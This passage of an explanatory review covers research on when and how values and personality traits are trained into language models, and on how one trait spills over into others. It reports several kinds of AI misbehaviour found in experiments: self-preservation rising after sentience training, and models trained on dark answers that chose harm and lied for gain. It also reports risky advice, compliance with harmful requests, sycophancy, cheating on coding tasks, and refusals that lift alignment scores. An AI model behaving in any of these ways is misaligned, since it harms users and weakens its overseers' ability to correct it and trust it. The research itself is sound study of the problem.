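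Achille and colleagues then kept the length of the blur at 40 passes and varied when it began. The blur did the most harm when it started around pass 30, and little or none when it started late in training. Because the duration was always the same, this is good evidence of a sensitive period.

By contrast, networks first trained on upside-down photographs or shuffled labels recovered without lasting harm once the researchers corrected the problem. Even random noise did less damage than blur, because noise contains nothing to learn, whereas blurred photographs train a network to rely on coarse shapes and ignore fine detail.

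To explain the result, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which is how much a network's output changes when its parameters change slightly. It rose steeply early in training and then fell, and networks were most vulnerable to blur when it was high. If the photographs became sharp only after that stage, the layers that normally process fine detail stayed underdeveloped.

The learning rate sets how much each example changes the parameters, and developers usually lower it during training, so later examples have less effect. This could explain part of the sensitive period but not all of it, because the period also appeared, and lasted longer, when the learning rate stayed constant. Strengthening weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, also lengthened the period.

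### Learning a second language late

Language models do not seem to have a similar period for learning languages. People usually find a new language harder to learn after childhood, but adults who emigrate rarely forget their first one. Children can forget theirs. Some Korean children adopted in France no longer recognized Korean, even though they had lived in Korea for as long as eight years before adoption.

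*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models show the same pattern. Some models learned two languages together, while others learned one and then the other. Both groups received the same amount of each language. Unlike human adults, the models that began their second language late learned it at least as well as the models that learned both together, and they forgot their first language when its text stopped.

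The researchers could produce the human pattern by making the model less changeable after it had learned its first language. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the model's prediction error:

penalty = strength × sum of (importance × change²) over all parameters

The importance of a parameter is its Fisher information for the first language. Changing a parameter of importance 10 by 0.1 adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the sum, while the same change to a parameter of importance 0.1 adds only 0.001. The model therefore learns the second language mainly by changing parameters that matter little for the first. It learns the second language less well but forgets less of the first.

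In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) applied the same penalty to a tiny model that learned English and then German or Finnish. They examined how the model represented 20 sentences in each language but not how well it used the languages, so the study does not show whether late learning is harder.

The image and language results are compatible if early training does lasting harm mainly when it fails to teach features the network will need later. A network trained first on blurred photographs has no reason to learn to detect fine edges, whereas one trained first on English learns things that help it with German. Values may be more like languages. A model trained first on stories about cruel people would still have to learn what kindness is, because the stories would include victims, rescuers and critics.

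### When should developers introduce values?

Developers can introduce material about values in pretraining, in fine-tuning, or in a stage between the two called midtraining. In 2025, Tice and colleagues added to pretraining documents that described AI systems as either well or badly behaved. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that the models behaved as the documents described across a variety of tests, and that the effect persisted through later training. Placing the documents near the end of training was somewhat less effective. This could indicate a sensitive period, but a lower learning rate near the end could also explain it.

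Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to make a model more compassionate toward animals. They trained one copy on about 3,000 documents, such as institutional reports in which concern for animals led to good results. They trained another on questions paired with compassionate answers, the usual format for fine-tuning. On a test of 26 new questions about animals, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%. The first also became more compassionate toward people, whom the documents had not mentioned. But its advantage over the second disappeared after they trained both on 5,000 unrelated examples.

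The first copy learned from documents about compassion containing about 5.12 million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 27 times the 0.19 million tokens used to train the second. Both copies began as the same finished assistant, so the experiment compares two kinds of material, not two stages of training. The AI model that graded the answers had also written the documents, and it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing.

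O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested whether midtraining can change what a model learns later. They midtrained a model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behave badly in a special mode, marked by an invented word, but behave well otherwise. They then trained it on 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mentioned the mode. Finally, they trained it to give risky medical, financial and sports advice while telling it that it was in the special mode.

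When the researchers stopped mentioning the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same final training but had not been trained on the documents. On tests of other bad behavior, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits from the risky-advice training, such as answering in German or in the style of Shakespeare, still carried over to other situations.

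The documents therefore limited the spread of bad behavior, and their effect survived much more unrelated training than the effect in the animal study did, perhaps because the amount of data was larger. But the method, which worked in a model with 120 billion parameters, did not work reliably in models with 30 billion or 550 billion. Instructions that resembled those used in the final training also brought some of the bad behavior back. A simpler method, telling the model during the final training that it is an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice, worked at least as well.

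The comparison model received no extra documents in midtraining, so the total amount of training was again unequal. The experiment shows that midtraining can affect later learning, but it does not show that the same documents would have had less effect at another stage.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning quickly erases behavior from earlier fine-tuning but not behavior from pretraining. This fits the tendency of fine-tuned models to drift back toward their base model. But pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning, so, as with the Romanian adoptees, the effects of timing and total exposure are hard to separate.

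### What would show a sensitive period for values?

Brains become less changeable partly because they mature. During childhood and adolescence, the brain removes connections it rarely uses and insulates others. Experience influences this process, and deprivation may keep some sensitive periods open longer. How much new data changes a neural network depends on the learning rate, the order of the data and what the network has already learned, rather than on its age. Engineers can change all three. Although nobody can return an adult's brain to infancy, engineers can go back to an earlier copy of a network and train it differently.

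The learning rate alone can determine whether early or late examples matter more. Suppose a model's kindness is a single number that starts at 0, and each example moves it 2% of the way toward that example's value. The model sees 100 kind examples, with a value of 1, and 100 indifferent ones, with a value of 0. The table shows the model's final kindness if the learning rate stays constant, and if engineers cut it to a fifth of its initial value halfway through.

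| | Constant learning rate | Rate cut to a fifth halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Kind examples first | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Kind examples last | 0.87 | 0.33 |

With a constant learning rate, the latest examples dominate, much as the second language displaced the first in the experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues. Cutting the rate makes the early examples matter more, but the model's only sensitive period is the one the engineers created.

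Researchers could test for a sensitive period in values by training several copies of a model on the same data and inserting the same documents about honesty at a different point in each. They would have to use the same learning rate at every insertion. They would also need to test each copy after the same amount of further training, because the effects of early documents would otherwise have longer to fade. Very early documents might have little effect simply because the model can't yet understand them.

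If documents had a larger or more lasting effect at one stage than at others under these conditions, that stage would be a sensitive period. The researchers could then give extra documents to the copies that received them at other stages. If enough extra documents produced an equally large and lasting effect, the period would be sensitive but not critical. None of the value experiments described here meets all these conditions.

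The same test could show whether timing affects which traits go together. Suppose training on documents about kindness to animals also made a model more honest if it happened early, but changed only the model's answers about animals if it happened late. A developer who wanted a broadly good character would then have reason to start early, even if the model ended up equally kind to animals either way.

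## Trait words and the structure that text carries

Developers can choose when a model is trained on documents about honesty or kindness, but ordinary text is already full of descriptions of people. Novels, obituaries, court reports and online arguments show which traits writers attribute to the same person. Psychologists began studying language almost a century ago because they hoped it would contain a ready-made list of the ways people differ.

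### From a dictionary to five or six factors

The lexical hypothesis is that people develop words for the personality differences they care about most. If it matters whether a neighbor will repay a loan, speakers will eventually need a word like "honest". *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who used a dictionary in 1884 to estimate how many English words describe character.

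In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged English dictionary and listed almost 18,000 words that could distinguish one person's behavior from another's. John, Naumann and Soto (2008) describe what psychologists did with the list in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*. About 4,500 of the words described lasting traits, while others described passing moods or were judgments such as "worthy". Factor analysis was slow and expensive at the time, so Raymond Cattell cut the 4,500 words to 35 variables in the 1940s. He believed there were 12 factors in people's ratings on these variables, but others who reanalyzed his data could not confirm this. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found five factors in ratings from eight samples.

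Those five could have been a product of Cattell's choice of variables. Lewis Goldberg therefore asked people to rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, and the same five appeared. Psychologists call them the Big Five:

- extraversion (talkative, energetic)
- agreeableness (cooperative, trustful)
- conscientiousness (orderly, dependable)
- neuroticism (anxious, easily upset)
- openness, also called intellect (imaginative, curious)

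Later studies in other languages complicated this result. In 2004 Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues compared studies of trait words in seven languages and proposed six factors, now known as HEXACO. The main addition is honesty-humility, which is nearly the opposite of the dark disposition discussed earlier. In *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, Saucier and Goldberg reviewed studies in English and 12 other languages and found that some reproduce the Big Five better than others.

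A trait word can also suggest more unity than people's behavior has. *Which personality traits are real?*, an online essay, reports a survey of concrete habits associated with 27 traits. Habits that seem easygoing, such as watching television in the evening and not worrying about exams, correlated at only about 0.06. "Creativity" covered two nearly unrelated things, solving problems at work and making art. The results come from one person's home-made questionnaire, but they are a useful warning that a common word need not name a single trait.

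### People, beliefs and meanings

Suppose a survey finds that people described as reckless are usually also described as impulsive. Reckless and impulsive behavior may actually occur in the same people. Raters may also believe that the two go together, and assume one when they have seen only the other. The words also overlap in meaning, so the same behavior can fit both descriptions.

Traits can be correlated even when the words for them have different meanings and few people would guess the correlation. Taller people, for example, score slightly higher on IQ tests. People can also be wrong about which traits go together. Many think of artists as absent-minded, which may be false. Word choice also depends on the rater's attitude. "Thrifty" and "stingy" describe much the same behavior, but a rater will probably call a friend thrifty and an enemy stingy.

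Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* that ratings can also correlate because of how much the rater likes the person, or because the rater tends to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. They warn that a single correlation may reflect any mixture of these influences.

Around 1980 Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that ratings from memory reflect the meanings of words more than what people did, which would make personality traits largely a fiction. Romer and Revelle (1984) reply in *Personality Traits* that people use word meanings when they observe behavior as well as when they remember it. An observer who writes down "aggressive" during a quarrel has already used the concept, so agreement between ratings and word meanings does not prove that memory distorted anything. Some clusters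 also appear in evidence that doesn't depend on adjectives. In the Dunedin Study, for example, childhood self-control predicted court convictions and the results of medical examinations.

Text mixes all three kinds of link. A popular stereotype can help a language model predict the next word as much as a fact about people can.

### Trait words in early language models

In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) tested whether text alone contains the factors that psychologists had found in surveys. They mainly used DeBERTa, a small model from Microsoft that fills in missing words. They gave it a sentence in which a speaker's friends describe the speaker's personality with three adjectives. The first two were blank, and the third was one of 435 trait words, such as "generous".

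For each blank, DeBERTa computes 1,024 numbers that represent what could plausibly fill it. Cutler and Condon averaged the numbers for the two blanks to get one list per trait word, then correlated the lists for every pair of words. "Kind" and "generous" tend to appear beside similar adjectives, so their lists are similar. They then ran the factor analysis as they would for a survey.

Cutler and Condon compared the factors with those in 899 sets of ratings in which people described themselves or others using the same 435 words. They measured similarity by congruence, which is 1 if the words have the same relative loadings on both factors. The first three factors had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, and resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. By the convention they adopt, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and only the first factor falls in that range.

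The correlations were much stronger than in the survey, with an average size of 0.25 compared with 0.09, although they mostly had the same sign. Cutler and Condon attribute the weaker survey correlations to noise, probably from real differences between the people rated.

The other difference is that neuroticism and openness did not appear as separate factors in any of the 18 models Cutler and Condon tried. They note that these two factors were also the least distinct in the survey, and conclude that the case for counting them among the most basic dimensions looks weaker. But the method or the models could equally explain why the factors did not appear. A 2024 study by Joseph Suh and colleagues recovered factors corresponding to all of the Big Five from the probabilities a language model gave to trait adjectives.

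The results also depended on the model's training data. A model trained to recognize abusive comments produced only one factor, and a model trained on medical records matched the survey poorly.

This method measures how similarly writers use words, so it is closest to the third kind of link, overlap in meaning. Cutler and Condon conclude that most of what the survey ratings have in common is also a matter of meaning. The lexical hypothesis predicts this if real differences between people shaped the vocabulary, but we would also expect it if the vocabulary shaped the ratings. We cannot tell from the comparison which happened.

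### Fictional characters and trait directions

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens inside a model while it acts out a trait. It compares a table of correlations built from human ratings with one built from a model.

The human table comes from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. The data contain 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters. After removing unsuitable scales and characters, Geng and colleagues averaged each character's ratings on each scale, which typically came from about 26 people. This gave each scale a list of 2,000 averages, one for each remaining character. The correlation between two lists shows, for example, whether characters rated as braver also tend to be rated as more loyal.

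The model table comes from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. For each scale, another model wrote ten everyday situations in which people at opposite ends of the scale would act differently.
2. Qwen responded to each situation as a character from one end of the scale. For "cunning", the instruction might name Petyr Baelish, a schemer from *Game of Thrones*. With five characters per end and three attempts at each situation, this gave 150 responses for each end.
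3. A third model scored the responses, and Geng and colleagues kept those that clearly expressed the intended trait.
4. They recorded Qwen's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at one layer while it wrote these responses. They averaged the activations for each end of the scale and subtracted one average from the other.

Each scale's direction is a list of 3,584 numbers that represents how Qwen's internal state changes between, for example, cowardly and brave behavior. The method worked for 385 scales, which form 73,920 pairs. Each pair has one correlation between its two directions and another from the human ratings.

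The trait correlations in people's ratings and those in the model correlate at 0.77, so traits that go together in people's ratings tend to have similar directions in the model. This figure doesn't measure the strength of the links, because it would be 1 even if every correlation in the model were half its human value. Near-synonyms explain little of the match, which was still 0.71 after Geng and colleagues removed pairs that human raters treat as almost interchangeable.

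The characters' names are a bigger concern. For each scale, Geng and colleagues chose the five characters that people rated highest and the five they rated lowest. If people rate the same character as both very kind and very warm, Qwen may play that character for both traits, which would make the two directions more similar. Some of the human pattern could therefore enter the model's table through the choice of characters.

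To check this, they repeated the procedure with only the trait word in the instruction. On the 220 scales where every version of the method worked, the match was 0.635 without names and 0.775 with them, so the model's table accounts for about 40% of the variation in the human one without names and 60% with them. Removing the names weakens the match but leaves most of it. The 220 scales may not be typical, because without a character to play, Qwen often failed to act out harmful traits clearly enough, which excluded a third of the 54 scales with a morally bad end. Harmful traits matter most for predicting whether bad behavior spreads.

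Two broad dimensions, intellectual competence and social warmth, accounted for 59% of the variation among Qwen's directions. In 1968, psychologists found the same two dimensions in people's impressions of others.

The directions also work on text that Qwen did not write. Geng and colleagues fed it lines spoken by 256 characters it had not played, and compared its activations with the trait directions. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings across all 385 scales. The correlation was negative for 5% of characters. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly, so his profile came out cold and selfish, whereas people who know the story rate him as warm.

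The human data in this comparison are impressions of fictional characters. Authors decide to make a villain both cruel and vain, and audiences judge the villain using their own beliefs. Because the characters are invented, nobody can check whether their traits actually go together. The match therefore shows that the model has learned something close to people's shared beliefs about character, helped by the meanings of the words. How well that describes real behavior depends on how accurate the beliefs are. Geng and colleagues also studied only one small model, Qwen, and did not test whether it uses these directions when it acts.

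### Predicting real people's answers

People's beliefs about which traits go together are fairly accurate, at least when many people pool them. In *Can AI Understand Human Personality?*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2024) asked laypeople, psychologists and the leading models of the time to guess how strongly people's answers correlate for 249 pairs of questionnaire statements, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". PersonalityMap is a specialized program trained on real survey correlations.

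| | Average error of a single guesser | Correlation of the median guesses with the real values |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Psychologists | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| PersonalityMap | 0.07 | 0.91 |

Both language models had smaller errors than most individual psychologists, but a crowd of laypeople was better at ranking the pairs from most negative to most positive. Laypeople tended to order the pairs correctly but misjudge the size of the correlations. The real values are correlations between questionnaire answers, so overlapping meanings probably made them easier to guess than correlations between actions would be.

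A harder test is to have a model answer as particular people. Liu, Lu and colleagues (*From Five Dimensions to Many*, 2025) gave models the answers of 816 Chinese adults to 20 questions about the Big Five. The models then predicted each person's answers to nine other questionnaires about subjects such as stress, resilience and coping. Correlations among the predicted scores closely matched those among the real scores, and the match was closer than a program achieved by comparing only the meanings of the questions. This is some evidence that models capture more than which words are similar.

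However, every model exaggerated the correlations. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a correlation of 0.30 in people's scores became about 0.43. Liu and colleagues think the models leave out the random errors people make when they fill in questionnaires. Suppose two traits truly correlate at 0.5 and each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7. People's scores will then correlate at 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.35. A model that answers without random errors will show the full 0.5, which is 1.43 times as much and close to the exaggeration Liu and colleagues found.

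Stereotyping could have the same effect. The models' written reasoning shows that they summarized each person in a few phrases and then answered from the summary. A model that has summarized a woman as anxious may then answer as if she were anxious about everything. The models that exaggerated most also predicted individuals best, which fits the first explanation better, though more capable models might do more of both.

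Models do much worse when they have to supply the structure themselves. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) told three models to be high or low on HEXACO traits, or left traits unspecified, and gave them a 100-question personality test. They then compared the correlations between the six traits, 15 in all, in each model with those in 500 people from five countries and regions. The match was 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

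The human groups matched one another at only 0.56, so DeepSeek came fairly close to the best score anyone could expect. The instructions may also have lowered the models' scores. If one prompt specifies an honest, disagreeable persona and another specifies a dishonest, agreeable one, a model that follows both will not show the usual human link between honesty and agreeableness.

Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, avoided this problem by giving models combinations of traits that occur in real people. Their sample of 473 adults had completed tests of the Big Five, enjoyment of hard thinking, and cognitive reflection (the tendency to question a tempting first answer). Each persona's instructions stated its levels of these traits. Of the 16 correlations clearly present in people, Gemini 3.5 Flash preserved 13, Claude Sonnet 5 preserved 11 and DeepSeek V4-Pro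 preserved 10, and no model reversed any.

Some correlations were also stronger in the models than in people. Two tests of cognitive reflection correlated at 0.36 in people but at 0.88 to 0.97 in the models whose scores varied. The correlation between enjoying hard thinking and openness was 0.29 in people and 0.18 to 0.29 higher in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The preserved correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the instructions already contained each persona's trait levels, in combinations that reproduced the human correlations. A model could preserve most of them by repeating those levels, without having learned anything about how traits go together. By contrast, the models in the study by Liu and colleagues had to infer traits they had not been given.

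### Knowing the structure without having the traits

A novelist can write a convincing miser without being stingy. A language model can likewise encode the fact that misers tend to be suspicious without being stingy or suspicious itself.

Weatherhead and colleagues found a gap between how language models describe a trait and how they act on it. One of their trick questions asks how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played people who dislike hard thinking, it matched their questionnaire answers, but it still answered every trick question correctly, however unreflective the persona. In two everyday situations that called for a decision, one about conflicting advice on a medicine, all four models tested consulted official sources far more often than people did.

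Questionnaires are also a poor guide to a model's own character. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared answers from 56 models with those of 20,993 people. Personality tests include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I worry a lot" and "I am usually relaxed". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but models that agreed more with one also tended to agree more with the other, for all of the Big Five traits. Five models gave the same answer to every statement. The pattern was weaker in the ten proprietary models, but still unlike the human one. A model that seems both anxious and extraverted on such a test may simply tend to agree with any statement.

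Text reflects which traits tend to go together, whether the pattern comes from genes, upbringing, the meanings of words or prejudice, and language models learn much of this pattern. A model can therefore infer that a cruel character is probably also dishonest, but this does not mean that a model that becomes crueler will also become more dishonest.

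## What happens to other traits when one is trained into a language model

Spillover is the change in one trait when researchers strengthen another. In October 2026, Hunter and colleagues measured it for 24 traits. Some come from human personality tests, such as agreeableness and narcissism. Others matter mainly in AI, such as claiming to be sentient or complying with harmful requests.

They used four methods to strengthen each trait:

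- instructing the model to show it
- showing the model eight example answers before each question
- fine-tuning the model on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with a score for the trait as the reward

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, a small chat model; its base model, which had gone through pretraining but not chat training; and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers did not use every method on every model, and they ran each combination of trait, method and model once. In 24 of 240 runs the target trait hardly changed, so they left those runs out.

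### Measuring spillover

Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. Changes near the ends of such a scale tend to look too small. A rise from 89 to 99 removes nearly all of the remaining shortfall, while a rise from 50 to 60 removes only a fifth of it. Hunter and colleagues therefore stretched the ends of the scale:

stretched score = ln((score + 0.5) / (100.5 − score))

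A rise from 50 to 60 now counts as 0.40, and a rise from 89 to 99 as 2.14. They averaged the stretched scores over at least 100 test questions per trait and compared the averages before and after training:

spillover from A to B = (average for B after training A − average for B before) / standard deviation for B

If a model's stretched honesty score averages 1.2 before training on cruelty and 0.6 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the spillover from cruelty to honesty is (0.6 − 1.2)/1.5 = −0.4. In a typical run, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target trait, some up and some down.

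### Do human trait clusters predict the side effects?

If models share human trait clusters, training a model to be narcissistic should also make it more power-hungry and less honest. Hunter and colleagues tested such forecasts by ranking pairs of traits from the largest expected increase to the largest expected decrease, then correlating the ranking with the observed spillover, meaning the change in traits that weren't trained. The table shows how well different forecasts matched the spillover from fine-tuning.

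| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with observed spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgment, without any theory | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning the same model on neutral examples | 0.34 |
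| Human trait correlations | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The effect in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

Human trait correlations predicted how training one trait would change others better than chance, with a correlation of 0.32 overall and 0.41 for the pairs most strongly related in people. Hunter and colleagues say that 0.32 is roughly half the predictable signal, since the three models' results correlate with one another at only about 0.69. That estimate is generous. Squaring 0.32 and 0.69 gives 10% and 48% of the variation, so human correlations capture closer to a fifth of what the models have in common.

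Claude estimated the human correlations among all 24 traits from a written list of personality research findings that the researchers gave it, so they are not direct survey results. Some of the errors may therefore be Claude's. Claude also did about as well when it could use any approach, so the instruction to rely on human psychology added nothing, though Claude probably draws on human psychology without being told to.

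The human forecast worked best for changes in narcissism, power-seeking, claims of superintelligence and compliance with harmful requests, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.71. It failed for self-preservation, where the correlation was −0.14. Personality tests have no close equivalent of a program's tendency to avoid being shut down.

It also failed where spillover ran mostly in one direction. Training a model to be honest and humble lowered its narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted, but training it to be narcissistic lowered its honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spite raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spite by only 0.12. A correlation between two human traits is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict such differences.

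Training on cooperation produced the most worrying failure. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but fine-tuning on cooperation lowered both agreeableness and concern for the user by 0.52. It also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. A cooperative assistant might be more willing to do what people ask, but that does not explain why it would become more punitive. Other traits that seem harmless also had bad side effects. Training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training them in virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, raised spite by 0.56.

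Each condition was run only once, so chance could have affected any of these figures, although the increases in harmful traits appeared in all three models. The overall correlations are more reliable because they cover hundreds of trait pairs. A larger problem is that example answers rarely show just one trait. If the answers that showed cooperation were also curt, the models may have learned curtness too.

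### Drift toward the base model

Some of the changes after cooperation training may have had little to do with cooperation. Hunter and colleagues found that certain traits changed in much the same way whichever trait they trained, an effect they call drift. On average, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on other traits lowered its concern for the user by 0.99 and raised its tendency to claim sentience by 0.72 and its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56.

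If training on almost anything lowers concern for the user by 0.99, and training on cooperation lowers it by only 0.52, then cooperation may have protected that concern. The comparison is rough, because the 0.52 is an average over all three models and the 0.99 is for Qwen3.5-9B alone. Drift would not explain all of the rise in harmful compliance.

Drift made Qwen3.5-9B more like its base model. The traits that drifted upward were mostly those on which the base model scored higher than the chat model, and the correlation between the drift and this difference was 0.88. Allowing for a general pull toward the middle of the scale reduced the correlation to 0.72. A likely explanation is that chat training had made the model caring and cautious, and further training on almost anything partly undid this.

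To see what fine-tuning does by itself, the researchers also trained each model on three sets of examples meant to show no particular trait. Qwen3.5-9B changed in the same directions but less. Its concern for the user fell by 0.34 and its harmful compliance rose by 0.15. Fine-tuning itself therefore seems to explain only part of the drift.

The source of the examples can also matter. In an earlier experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on neutral answers written by other models. Answers from Qwen3-8B moved Llama's traits toward Qwen's, with a correlation of 0.90 between the changes and the original differences between the two models. The correlation was 0.71 for answers from GPT-4.1-mini and no better than chance for answers from Nemotron.

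Drift is the same whichever trait is trained, so its correlation of 0.58 does not show that human trait clusters are irrelevant. Human correlations can predict only the part of spillover that depends on the trained trait. A fairer test would subtract drift from every result and measure how well human correlations predict what remains.

### Three clusters of model traits

Hunter and colleagues then looked for factors, treating each altered version of a model as one subject, as psychologists do with people. They had 73 to 89 versions of each model and used the 19 traits closest to human personality. Three factors accounted for about half of the variation in those traits.

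| Factor | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall as they rise |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy, claiming sentience, acquiring resources | |
| Care | Agreeableness, concern for the user, concern for animals, virtue ethics | Punitiveness, spite, neuroticism |
| Principle | Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | |

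The names in the first column are shorthand for the traits beside them. All three factors appeared in all three models, with congruences of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The number of factors is less certain, because one model's data supported a fourth and the fine-tuning runs alone supported only one or two.

The models' trait clusters are similar to human ones but not identical. In people, low honesty-humility is almost the same as the general dark disposition discussed earlier, but in the models, honesty and humility varied largely separately from narcissism and power-seeking. Spite clustered with a lack of care instead of with narcissism. Cooperation clustered more with following rules than with being kind, which may help explain why training for cooperation did not make the models nicer.

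### Training models on dark answers

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, found much less separation between bad traits. They gave 318 people questionnaires on narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and empathy, along with moral dilemmas and opportunities to lie for money. They then fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer standard questionnaires as an extremely narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian person would. Other versions learned all three sets of answers, or the opposite answers, making 56 fine-tuned models in total. The smallest training set had only 36 statements, each followed by "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

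The researchers tested the models on a different questionnaire that shared no statements with the training data. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
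| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

All the dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait they had learned, partly because the untrained models already scored highest on it. Psychopathy rose the most in every dark version, and training on Machiavellian answers raised it more than training on psychopathic answers did (by 1.70 compared with 1.42). Training on the opposite answers lowered all three traits. The models seem to have learned mostly to play a bad or a good person, and only a little about which kind.

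The effects extended beyond personality questionnaires. In dilemmas where harming someone is wrong by any common standard, untrained models chose harm 22% of the time. The Machiavellian versions chose it 54% of the time, the psychopathic ones 50% and the narcissistic ones 40%. Narcissistic versions told the most self-serving lies, 1.62 out of a possible three, compared with 1.03 for untrained models.

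Lulla and colleagues think these profiles mirror the human ones, since lying also went with narcissism in their human sample. But that comparison is weak, because their measures predicted narcissism worse than guessing the average when tested on people whose data they had held back. The same method explained about 54% of the variation in psychopathy, mainly through low empathy, so the human evidence is much stronger for that trait.

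Fine-tuning also made the models so prone to short answers that they were of limited use for anything else. The dilemmas and lying tasks required a simple choice, so we can't infer from good performance on them how these models would behave in a long conversation.

### Do questionnaires show how a model behaves?

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 chat models behaved as their questionnaire answers would suggest. The models described their own personality and self-control, then did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model gave its view on a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides.

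Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically clear. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from studies of people, about as many as chance would produce. Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model matched the direction found in people 82% of the time, but the results for GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) could be due to chance.

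Instructions also changed the models' self-descriptions more than their behavior. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models described themselves as far more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Telling them to have more self-control raised their self-control scores but didn't reliably make them more careful in a card game.

Some of these tasks may be poor measures of the traits. We often learn little about a person from a single test, such as the marshmallow test, and risk-taking games were only inconsistently related to dark traits in Lulla and colleagues' human sample. Even so, a questionnaire score is not enough to show that a model's behavior has changed. The dilemmas and lies are better evidence for spillover among dark traits than the questionnaire scores. Hunter and colleagues' scores come from the models' answers to varied situations.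 This is closer to behavior than a self-description, but it is not the same as observing what a model does.

### Training good traits

The OpenAI reinforcement learning study described at the start did test behavior, including whether models cheat on programming tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of one model's ordinary training with conversations in which they rewarded 15 good traits. This model did better than one with only ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations, and the improvement was statistically clear on 30 of those. It did clearly worse on three.

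The best evidence of spillover comes from a version whose special conversations were all about health. It did better than the ordinary model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. A version trained without health or science conversations also gave better answers about health.

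Rewarding the good traits produced clear gains on seven of the ten evaluations the researchers checked. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no clear gains on any of the ten, so the conversations alone did not cause the improvement.

A model can also score well on alignment tests by refusing to answer. The model trained on good traits refused 24% of the requests in these tests, compared with 13% for the ordinary model. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two only on questions that both had answered, and the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

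However, much of the improvement was in the traits the researchers had rewarded, which seven of those 20 evaluations measured. Based on the published figures, the average gain was 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other 13, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores for scheming and for deception in the model's written reasoning hardly changed. Refusing may be the right response in some of these tests, so leaving refusals out could hide real improvement.

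*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* found a similar effect in a much smaller model. The researchers took a version of Mistral 7B that had learned only to be helpful and trained it on 500 safety examples, either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. Either set made the model safer in general, including on kinds of request that the researchers had removed from the examples.

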